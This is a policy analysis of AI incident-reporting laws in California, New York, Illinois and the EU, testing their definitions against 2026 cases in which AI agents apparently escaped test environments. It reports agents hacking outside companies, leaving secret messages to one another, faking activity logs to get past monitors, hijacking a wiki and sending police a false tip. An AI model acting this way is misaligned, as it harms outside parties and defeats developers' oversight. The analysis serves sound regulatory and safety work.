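News-based databases can't count failures that companies keep secret. If someone copies an unreleased AI model, or the model misleads the engineers who monitor it, the developer may be the only one who knows. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have therefore passed laws that require developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to report certain failures to the authorities.

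Only some of these duties apply in December 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), a policy group. The duties in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027. The three states share a narrow definition of an incident, under which a developer would not always have to report that thieves had copied its most dangerous model.

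### Four kinds of incident in California

California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), any company that has trained such a model or begun to must report incidents, whatever its revenue. A business that only runs its product on someone else's model doesn't have to report them.

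A developer must report any "critical safety incident", which can be a breach of the model's weights, a catastrophic harm, a loss of control of the model, or deception of the developer by the model. Each type of event qualifies only if it meets its own condition.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under this clause, developers must report unauthorised access to the weights, a change to them or their removal only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report it under this clause until somebody was hurt as a result, and it might never learn of the injury.

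Catastrophic harm has the highest cutoff. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
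- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

An incident occurs when harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The natural reading is that the harm itself must pass the cutoff, because a risk of killing more than 50 people has hardly materialised if ten people die. The clause doesn't state this requirement.

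Because the law's cutoff applies to a "single incident", whether a developer must report harm can depend on what officials count as one incident. Suppose a model commits 100 separate frauds that cost $20 million each. The losses total $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near the cutoff. If California officials treated the frauds as one incident, the developer would have to report them. The law also excludes three kinds of risk: those from information that is already public in much the same form, those from lawful activity by the federal government, and those from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

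Under SB 53, loss of control of a model must be reported if it causes death or bodily injury. The law doesn't define "loss of control". It also doesn't require the injury to be serious, so a broken wrist would probably be enough. But if a model that was out of control destroyed $900 million of data and injured nobody, the event would fall outside this clause and below the catastrophic cutoff.

Only the deception clause covers events in which nobody is harmed. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

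If engineers set up a test to see whether a model will lie to its overseers, and it does, they don't have to report the lie. That is sensible, because a duty to report every bad test result would give companies a reason to test less. But the exclusion doesn't seem to apply if the model falsifies its logs during a test of its programming skills, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception. The company would still have to decide whether the false logs showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law gives no measure for this, so two careful companies could reach different answers about the same behaviour.

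Only the deception clause excludes evaluations, so a developer could not use that exclusion to avoid reporting a loss of control that caused an injury during a test. The deception clause also doesn't cover a model that breaks its rules openly or one that deceives a customer instead of its developer.

Developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the near-final bill, explains that they still have 15 days to inform Cal OES in such cases. A report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal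 use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas NHTSA requires carmakers to update theirs.

Summaries of the law can make it sound broader than it is. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, gave "loss of model control" as an example of a reportable incident without mentioning the injury condition. Anyone relying on that summary would expect developers to report every loss of control of a frontier model.

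### New York and Illinois copy the definition

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally a rather different law. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace its whole text with that of California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that used much of the Californian text. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025, and the agreed amendment became law in March 2026, according to *The new frontier*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

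That amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats clause by clause California's four kinds of critical safety incident, with the same cutoffs and the same exclusion for evaluations. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of its provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

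A shared definition should make the three states' records easier to compare, but their reporting deadlines differ. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours, and California gives them 15 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The 72 hours begin once a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, while California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident.

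Suppose a company's engineers have good reason to believe on 5 June that a critical safety incident has occurred, and they confirm it on 25 June. The company must report it to New York and Illinois by 8 June. California's deadline is 20 June if "discovering" an incident means having good reason to believe it occurred, or 10 July if it means being sure. Under the second reading, the company could report to California more than a month after it told the other two states.

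Developers may work to the shortest deadline. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many frontier model developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. That seems plausible for deadlines, but it won't add more kinds of events to the record, because all three states define incidents equally narrowly.

New York and Illinois can both seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident, and up to $3 million for later violations. A large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the first penalty would be less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but neither state's civil penalty for failing to report applies to them.

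Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The auditors will check, among other things, whether a company follows its own published safety framework, which must cover how it identifies critical safety incidents. They might find that a company is overlooking incidents, although the act doesn't expressly tell them to check the incident reports.

### Two separate duties in the European Union

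The EU AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", and sets a much lower cutoff. The definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, covers malfunctions and other incidents in which an AI system causes one of these outcomes, whether directly or indirectly:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
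- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU's definition, a single death is enough to make an incident serious. A recruitment system that illegally rejected women could also cause a serious incident in Europe, but no American state would count it as a critical safety incident. The EU's definition covers only harm that has happened, so it leaves out near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. A model that deceived its developer but harmed nobody might therefore be reportable in California but not under the EU's definition.

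The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. They must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other incidents.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

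The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 doesn't, for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category includes the removal of a model's weights, whether by thieves or by the model itself. Signatories therefore have to report some thefts that SB 53 doesn't cover. A company that hasn't signed could argue that a theft alone isn't a serious incident, since the Act's definition doesn't mention weights.

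One event can trigger both duties. If a frontier model powers a recruitment tool that breaks discrimination law, the tool's provider may have to report to a national authority and the model's provider to the AI Office. Adding the two sets of reports would count the event twice.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start that same month, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 depends on the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so it should have little to apply to in December 2026, and Article 55 is the main duty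 for frontier developers for now.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 | December 2027 or later, as agreed in May 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same, if the model has a link to New York | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Providers of high-risk systems |
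| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Near misses | Only deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Same | Not in the Act; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | No |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 2, 10 or 15 days |
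| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The AI Office | National market authority |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary by January 2029 | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports |

In the states, the 24-hour reports go to the police or another suitable authority.

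### What the public will see

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, the law that lets people request documents from state agencies. The exemption, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers the whole report, so a journalist can't use the act to obtain even a redacted copy. Cal OES and the attorney general may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

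According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can also submit reports through the same confidential portal as developers. Cal OES must review the developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. The report doesn't have to break the total down by kind or describe any single event. It covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous report, regardless of when they happened. If a developer reports an incident in December and Cal OES reviews it in February, it goes in the following year's report. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, and the law doesn't make clear whether it could omit an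 entire incident for that reason.

Reports will be hard to anonymize without losing useful detail, because so few companies train frontier models. Specialists might identify a company from one sentence about how a model deceived its developer. NASA removes names from its aviation reports and still publishes what happened, but it draws on far more pilots and airlines than there are frontier developers.

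Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how a model got around its monitors could help someone attack the same monitors, and companies may write more candidly if competitors can't read their reports. These reasons justify withholding technical details, but they are weaker grounds for withholding the date and kind of each incident, which would let outsiders see whether a total of five incidents referred to deceptions or deaths.

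New York and Illinois have similar exemptions and will produce similar summaries. New York's first is set for January 2028 under the codified RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *§ 1422. Reporting*, 2026), and Illinois's is due by January 2029. A developer whose model operates in all three states may have to report one incident to each, so adding the three totals could count the same incident three times. Because the summaries are anonymous, readers would have no reliable way to find the duplicates. NHTSA, by contrast, gives reports of the same crash a shared identifier.

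A future federal rule could also reduce California's total without making any model safer. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting rule in place of California's if it is at least roughly as strict, even if companies following it send nothing to the state. Suppose four developers report two incidents each in a year, and three then switch to the federal rule. California's count could fall from eight to two even if the number of incidents stayed the same. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers that follow a federal rule to send the state copies of their reports at the same time.

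California officials will receive information that the incident totals leave out. Large developers in the state must send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Employees who work on critical safety incidents can also report dangers to the attorney general. The state might learn from either source about a near miss that falls outside the incident definition, but these documents are confidential too.

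### What earlier drafts covered

The legislatures narrowed both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before any company had to report under them. The Californian committee's July 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), describes a version of the bill with far fewer conditions on what counted as a reportable incident. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counted even if nobody was hurt, and loss of control counted if it damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. Deception of the developer counted even if it wasn't shown to increase risk, though this version already excluded evaluations.

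In a hypothetical year, a developer has one theft of model weights and one loss of control that destroys $300 million of data. Its models also deceive its monitors ten times in ordinary use, and two of those deceptions demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody is injured. The July draft would have required 12 reports, while the final law requires two.

The definition of catastrophic risk also changed. The July draft applied to harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which might well have covered the 100 frauds described earlier. It also included models that "assist in a cyberattack". The final text covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so a $2 billion attack in which a hacker directed the model step by step could fall outside it. The final law is broader in one respect, since its casualty cutoff is more than 50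 people and the draft's was more than 100.

New York's first version, which the legislature passed in 2025, covered near misses more directly. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "safety incident" as either a known critical harm (at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage) or one of several warning signs. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use. A warning sign counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The definition did not exclude evaluations. Sidhu and colleagues describe this version as tied to critical-harm thresholds, but that is true of only half the definition. The warning signs covered events that had not yet harmed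 anyone, and New York dropped most of them when it adopted California's text.

The September analysis of SB 53 lists several changes made to address opponents' concerns, including limiting some incidents "to those that actually result in harm." Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while the AI company Anthropic supported it. The analysis doesn't record the objection to this clause, but a reasonable one is that the July draft, read literally, would have required developers to report whenever an employee opened a file of weights without permission or a model deceived its monitor about something trivial. An office that received thousands of such reports might overlook an important one.

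The final text overcorrects, though, if the aim is early warning. In SB 53, the legislature declared that timely reports would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. According to the committee's analysis, the purpose is to catch potential harms before they become catastrophes. But under three of the four clauses, a developer has nothing to report until somebody has died or been injured, or the damage has passed $1 billion. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy. They add that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

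From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The committee expects that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing power to build a model capable of catastrophic harm, so a fixed cutoff of 10²⁶ operations could miss dangerous models. Any change would alter which companies report, and therefore the total number of incidents reported. The department's yearly review doesn't have to consider the definition of "critical safety incident". In New York and Illinois, annual reports must include any recommended changes to the law as a whole, which could include changes to that definition.

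## Did the AI containment failures of 2026 meet the legal definitions?

The first real test of these definitions came in July 2026, six months after California's law took effect. OpenAI was internally testing how well several of its models could hack. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This was a containment failure, meaning that an AI model acted outside the environment its developer meant to confine it to. Lawmakers had dangerous failures of frontier models in mind when they passed reporting laws, but lawyers still disagree about whether any of those laws covered this one.

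### The attack on Hugging Face

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, played a smaller part. Both ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI was testing the most they could do. Many copies ran at once as agents, and although each was supposed to work alone, they found a way to leave one another messages. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they did so while looking for the answers to the test.

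The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and access details for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) also reported in its first account of the event that the models had used four accounts on four other services without permission. The event did not affect OpenAI's customers or products, and there were no reports of physical injury.

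Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. Its staff connected the alarm to the attack the next day, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

### Four clauses and no injuries

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require harm that did not occur. OpenAI lost control of the agents for a time, but the loss-of-control clause applies only if somebody dies or suffers a bodily injury. The clause on model weights has the same condition, so it would not have applied even if the agents had copied an OpenAI model. The models did carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, which is one of the kinds of conduct the law lists for the catastrophic-harm clause, but the attack came nowhere near the clause's cutoff of more than 50 casualties or $1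 billion of damage.

The remaining category is deception of the developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, but thought it arguable that any deception had happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. They thought the hardest condition to satisfy was that the event demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

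Evidence of deception has improved since July, when nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. That makes deception considerably more likely, but whether it fits the clause depends on whom the agents meant to mislead. Faking a log to get past OpenAI's monitors would fit, but misleading Hugging Face would not.

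If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's 15-day deadline fell on 4 August, about three weeks before outsiders published the best evidence of deception. OpenAI already had the logs and could have judged sooner whether the incident involved deception.

### Did the law exclude the test?

Some press coverage gave a simpler explanation for why OpenAI did not have to report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Mission Local described reportable incidents in general as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

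The statute doesn't support this. Its exclusion applies only to the deception clause, and only when an evaluation was designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but it set the tasks inside an isolated environment, and as Arnold and Llerena point out, nothing suggests that OpenAI contemplated an attack on a real company when it designed the test. This weakens the argument that a hacking test invites a model to get round controls of every kind, including its developer's.

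State officials didn't think the event was reportable either. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

Neither statement specifies which condition the event failed to meet. Three of the clauses don't apply because the event caused no injuries and did not reach the $1 billion cutoff. The unmet condition must therefore be in the fourth clause, and by far the most likely candidate is "materially increased catastrophic risk", because it is the only part of that clause that resembles a threshold.

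The attack may have demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines to include the chance that a model will carry out an unsupervised cyberattack causing more than $1 billion of damage. Before July, nobody had publicly documented a frontier model attacking an outside company on this scale without instructions. OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". This suggests that the risk had materially increased, or at least that people had learned materially more about it. Arnold and Llerena reply that the damage was small and far from mass harm, and that most gains in capability raise the possible consequences of a model's actions. They also point out that the test is circular, because officials may need the information in a report to judge whether an event demonstrates greater risk,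 but the developer has to report the event only if it does.

Cal OES's view is therefore defensible, but the law's wording also allows other interpretations, and a more cautious company than OpenAI might have filed a report. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the hack. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so if a similar incident happened in 2027, it would be equally unclear whether it had to be reported in any of the three states.

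### The European route

The answer may be different under European law. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published by the legal website Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident in July was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future incidents may not be. They note that OpenAI disclosed it to the EU's AI Office. The incident was reportable only if the Act covers at least one of the models involved and the attack counts as a serious incident.

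The Act regulates products, so its duty to report serious incidents applies once a provider places a model on the EU market. It exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not on the market. According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, the exemption doesn't cover testing in the real world, but nobody has settled whether it applies when a model leaves a closed test by itself and reaches real systems. The research model behind most of the July attack might therefore fall outside the Act.

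The European Commission reads the law more broadly. It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission also told Tech Policy Press that the duty to assess and mitigate risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that models never released to the public may fall under the Act. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts had not agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is still testing. The lifecycle duty also gives only limited support to the broader reading, because it may apply only to models that eventually reach the market.

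OpenAI probably can't rely on this gap for the July attack, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale and helped cause the harm. Its agents reproduced part of the attack and made private data public.

Harm is harder to establish. The Act's definition requires that an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed outcomes. Hugging Face's servers are not obviously critical infrastructure and nobody's health suffered, so the remaining possibilities are serious harm to property or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The property clause applies if control of dozens of servers and the exposure of private data amount to serious harm. The rights clause might apply if the data included personal information. Both arguments are uncertain because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

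The voluntary code of practice strengthens the case. OpenAI has signed it, and its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would have expired on 25 July if OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July. A voluntary code can't widen the definition in the Act, but it is good evidence that its drafters considered this kind of event serious.

Bastians and Herbosch are probably right about July. Their worry about future events would apply if, in 2027, only an unreleased research model escaped and it read files at an outside company without copying or damaging anything. To require a report, the AI Office would need both its broad reading of "market" and a generous view of what counts as serious harm. The company's engineers might find such an escape almost as alarming as the one in July.

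The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the summer's incidents were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting on the Commission's questions to the two companies in late November.

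### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It then announced that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during tests. By September it had disclosed a fourth case, and in an assessment that month it explained that a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. Anthropic judged this behaviour reckless but found no attempt at concealment. If that is correct, the intrusions fall outside the deception clause, whatever they show about catastrophic risk. However, this is Anthropic's judgement of its own models, and no state official has to check it.

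Meta then disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked another company. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reports that Meta also blamed a "misconfiguration". The start-up Irregular, which had run the test, traced the episode to the same test-environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

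Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular. Google said the model had mistakenly treated the login details it used as within the scope of the test, Soares reports. A mistake about the rules is not deception, so this event too probably falls outside the fourth clause of California's definition.

The timeline lists seven intrusions for these three companies if we count each organisation attacked, or three if we count each developer. An investigator interested in causes might count Anthropic's and Meta's cases together, since one faulty set-up seems to have caused both. Neither SB 53 nor the EU definition specifies which way of counting an official total should use.

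None of the seven failures is known to have injured anyone, so the three Californian clauses that require harm don't apply. In Europe, the answer depends on whether each model was on the market and how much damage it did to its victims. The companies have published too little about the damage to determine whether the failures meet the European definition.

### A false tip, a wiki and a missing report

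Containment failures need not involve hacking. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the case in October in a review of unintended actions during its tests and internal use, and Fortune reported that the police site had marked the tip as spam. The deception clause doesn't cover the case because any deception was of the police, not Anthropic. It probably wasn't a serious incident under the EU's definition either. If detectives had arrested somebody because of the tip, the model could have contributed indirectly to a breach of that person's rights, and a similar event in Europe might then have qualified.

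OpenAI's agents also took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, although nobody had shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the requirement to report "without undue delay".

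In an earlier event, in May, the company's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that it knew of the event but had received no incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but concedes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an event must be to require a report.

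A filing is therefore weak evidence that an event met the definition. OpenAI may have reported the wiki out of caution. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The table applies both definitions to all seven cases. "Harm clauses" means the three Californian clauses that require death, injury or very large damage.

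| Event | SB 53: harm clauses | SB 53: deception clause | EU: serious incident | What regulators are known to have received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face, July | No | Uncertain; Cal OES says below the threshold | Probably | OpenAI told the AI Office |
| Anthropic models hack outside organisations | No | Probably not; Anthropic found no concealment | Uncertain; depends on the damage and the models' market status | Anthropic gave the AI Office documents |
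| Meta model hacks a company | No | Uncertain; little public detail | Uncertain, for the same reasons | Nothing made public |
| Google model hacks three companies, May | No | Probably not; the model reportedly misjudged the rules | Uncertain, for the same reasons | Nothing made public |
| Claude model sends police a false tip, July | No | No; it did not deceive its developer | Probably not | Nothing made public |
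| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | No | Uncertain; depends on whether they hid it from OpenAI | Uncertain; no measurable harm shown | OpenAI filed an EU incident report |
| OpenAI models interact with RubyGems, May | No | Uncertain; little public detail | Uncertain; press reports treat it as reportable | No formal EU report when Euractiv asked |

Every cell in the second column is a definite "no". The other columns all contain uncertain cells, each of which depends on facts that the developer holds or on a phrase that no court has interpreted.

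### If the official record were the only one

None of the breakouts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If Cal OES treats the other cases the same way, none of the seven cases in the table will appear in its first yearly summary, due from January 2027. A summary showing no incidents could mean that frontier models never escaped that year, that they escaped repeatedly without injuring anyone, or that companies ignored the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

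The public would learn no more from the European record, because the AI Office has no duty to publish the reports it receives. Outsiders know about the wiki filing only because a spokesperson confirmed it. California would have kept a report on the Hugging Face attack confidential too.

Nearly everything outsiders know about these events therefore comes from disclosures that no incident law required. OpenAI published a timeline of what its agents did, which showed that an internal team had noticed some of them using the internet without permission in late May, well before the attack. It also let METR and Redwood Research examine the models' behaviour. But because OpenAI was sharing this information voluntarily, it could limit what they examined. The two organisations could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked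 or how it had handled the incident.

Some of the disclosures were also less voluntary than they look. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had connected it to an OpenAI test. Outside researchers found the German wiki. Google confirmed the May intrusions only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal in June, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.

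### Why candid companies can look worse

In the week of OpenAI's announcement, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not mean they had no similar events to reveal. KQED was right about Google, whose Gemini model had hacked three companies two months earlier. Anyone who ranked developers by their public records that week would have placed Google above OpenAI only because Google had not yet disclosed the hacks.

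The distortion can be large. Suppose one developer has ten containment failures in a year, searches its logs, finds eight and publishes them all. A second has 20, finds five because it looks less hard, and publishes one. The public record shows eight failures for the first developer and one for the second, although the second had twice as many. In the formula from the first section, the first developer has more yes answers to "did anyone notice?" and "did the record-keeper publish it?", which raises its published total.

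Arnold and Llerena predicted in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents fit that prediction but are weak evidence for it. Based on what is publicly known, OpenAI's attack was also the most serious of these events, so a regulator would have had good reason to start with OpenAI anyway.

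Staying silent can also hurt a company if the truth comes out. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", and Reuters established that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they confirmed it. A company deciding whether to speak must therefore guess how likely somebody else is to find out. Discovery is fairly likely when a model breaks into another firm, which has its own logs and reasons to complain. Silence is least risky for the company when a model misleads its developer's monitors without leaving the developer's systems, because there may be no outsider to notice.

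## How can a real change in safety be told from a change in definition?

Outsiders can do little about failures that a company never discloses. They can more easily correct for a change in the counting rules, because the change is usually written down and dated, and the older records often survive. American workplace injury statistics are a good test of methods for making this correction, because people have argued for years about why the official total fell so far.

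Private employers recorded about 6.8 million injuries and illnesses in 1992 and 4.4 million in 2003, a fall of 35.8 per cent. The Department of Labor took this to mean that work had become safer. In 2007 the researchers Friedman and Forst argued that most of the fall reflected changes in the record-keeping rules of OSHA, the workplace safety agency. They used join-point regression, which fits connected trend lines to a series and estimates when the slope changes. The estimated changes were in 1995 and 2001. Recorded cases fell by 0.5 per cent a year before 1995, 3.1 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000, and 8.3 per cent a year from 2001 to 2003.

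Friedman and Forst matched each bend in the trend to a change in OSHA's rules and assumed that, without those changes, the count would have kept falling at its initial rate. At that rate, it would have fallen by about 408,000 by 2003. It actually fell by 2.4 million, so they attributed the other 2 million, or 83 per cent of the decline, to the rule changes.

### Dates, old records and dual coding

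An analyst should begin by listing every rule change with its date. OSHA's main change to its rules for recording injuries came in January 2002. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the injury figures, explains it in *Occupational injury and illness* (Wiatrowski, 2004). A cut closed with a butterfly bandage no longer counted, because the new rule treated the bandage as first aid. An injury that flared up again after 30 days no longer had to be recorded as a new case. Other changes added cases. For example, a needle stick now counted if another person's blood might have contaminated the needle, even if the worker needed no treatment.

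An analyst can use the list to predict which categories should rise and which should fall. Hospitals, where needle sticks are common, recorded 265,700 injuries in 2001 and 296,100 in 2002. Injuries in restaurants and bars fell from 283,700 to 247,500 over the same period. The injury rate in hospitals rose too, so extra staff can't explain the whole increase, and the needle-stick rule is a likely cause.

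Friedman and Forst's case for their other date, 1995, is weaker. OSHA began to collect injury data by post and electronically that year, and they argued that employers reported less once they expected fewer visits. That is plausible, but it is a claim about employers' behaviour, and according to Wiatrowski the basic definition of a recordable case stayed the same from 1972 to 2001. A list of dates will also miss any change that nobody recorded, as when air traffic managers relabelled their controllers' errors.

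The next step is to recount every year under one definition so that the years can be compared. This works when the new definition is narrower and the old records are detailed enough to apply it, as researchers found with hospital infections. It wouldn't have worked for OSHA's rule, which also added cases. Nobody had to log untreated needle sticks in 2001, so a recount of that year's logs couldn't find them all.

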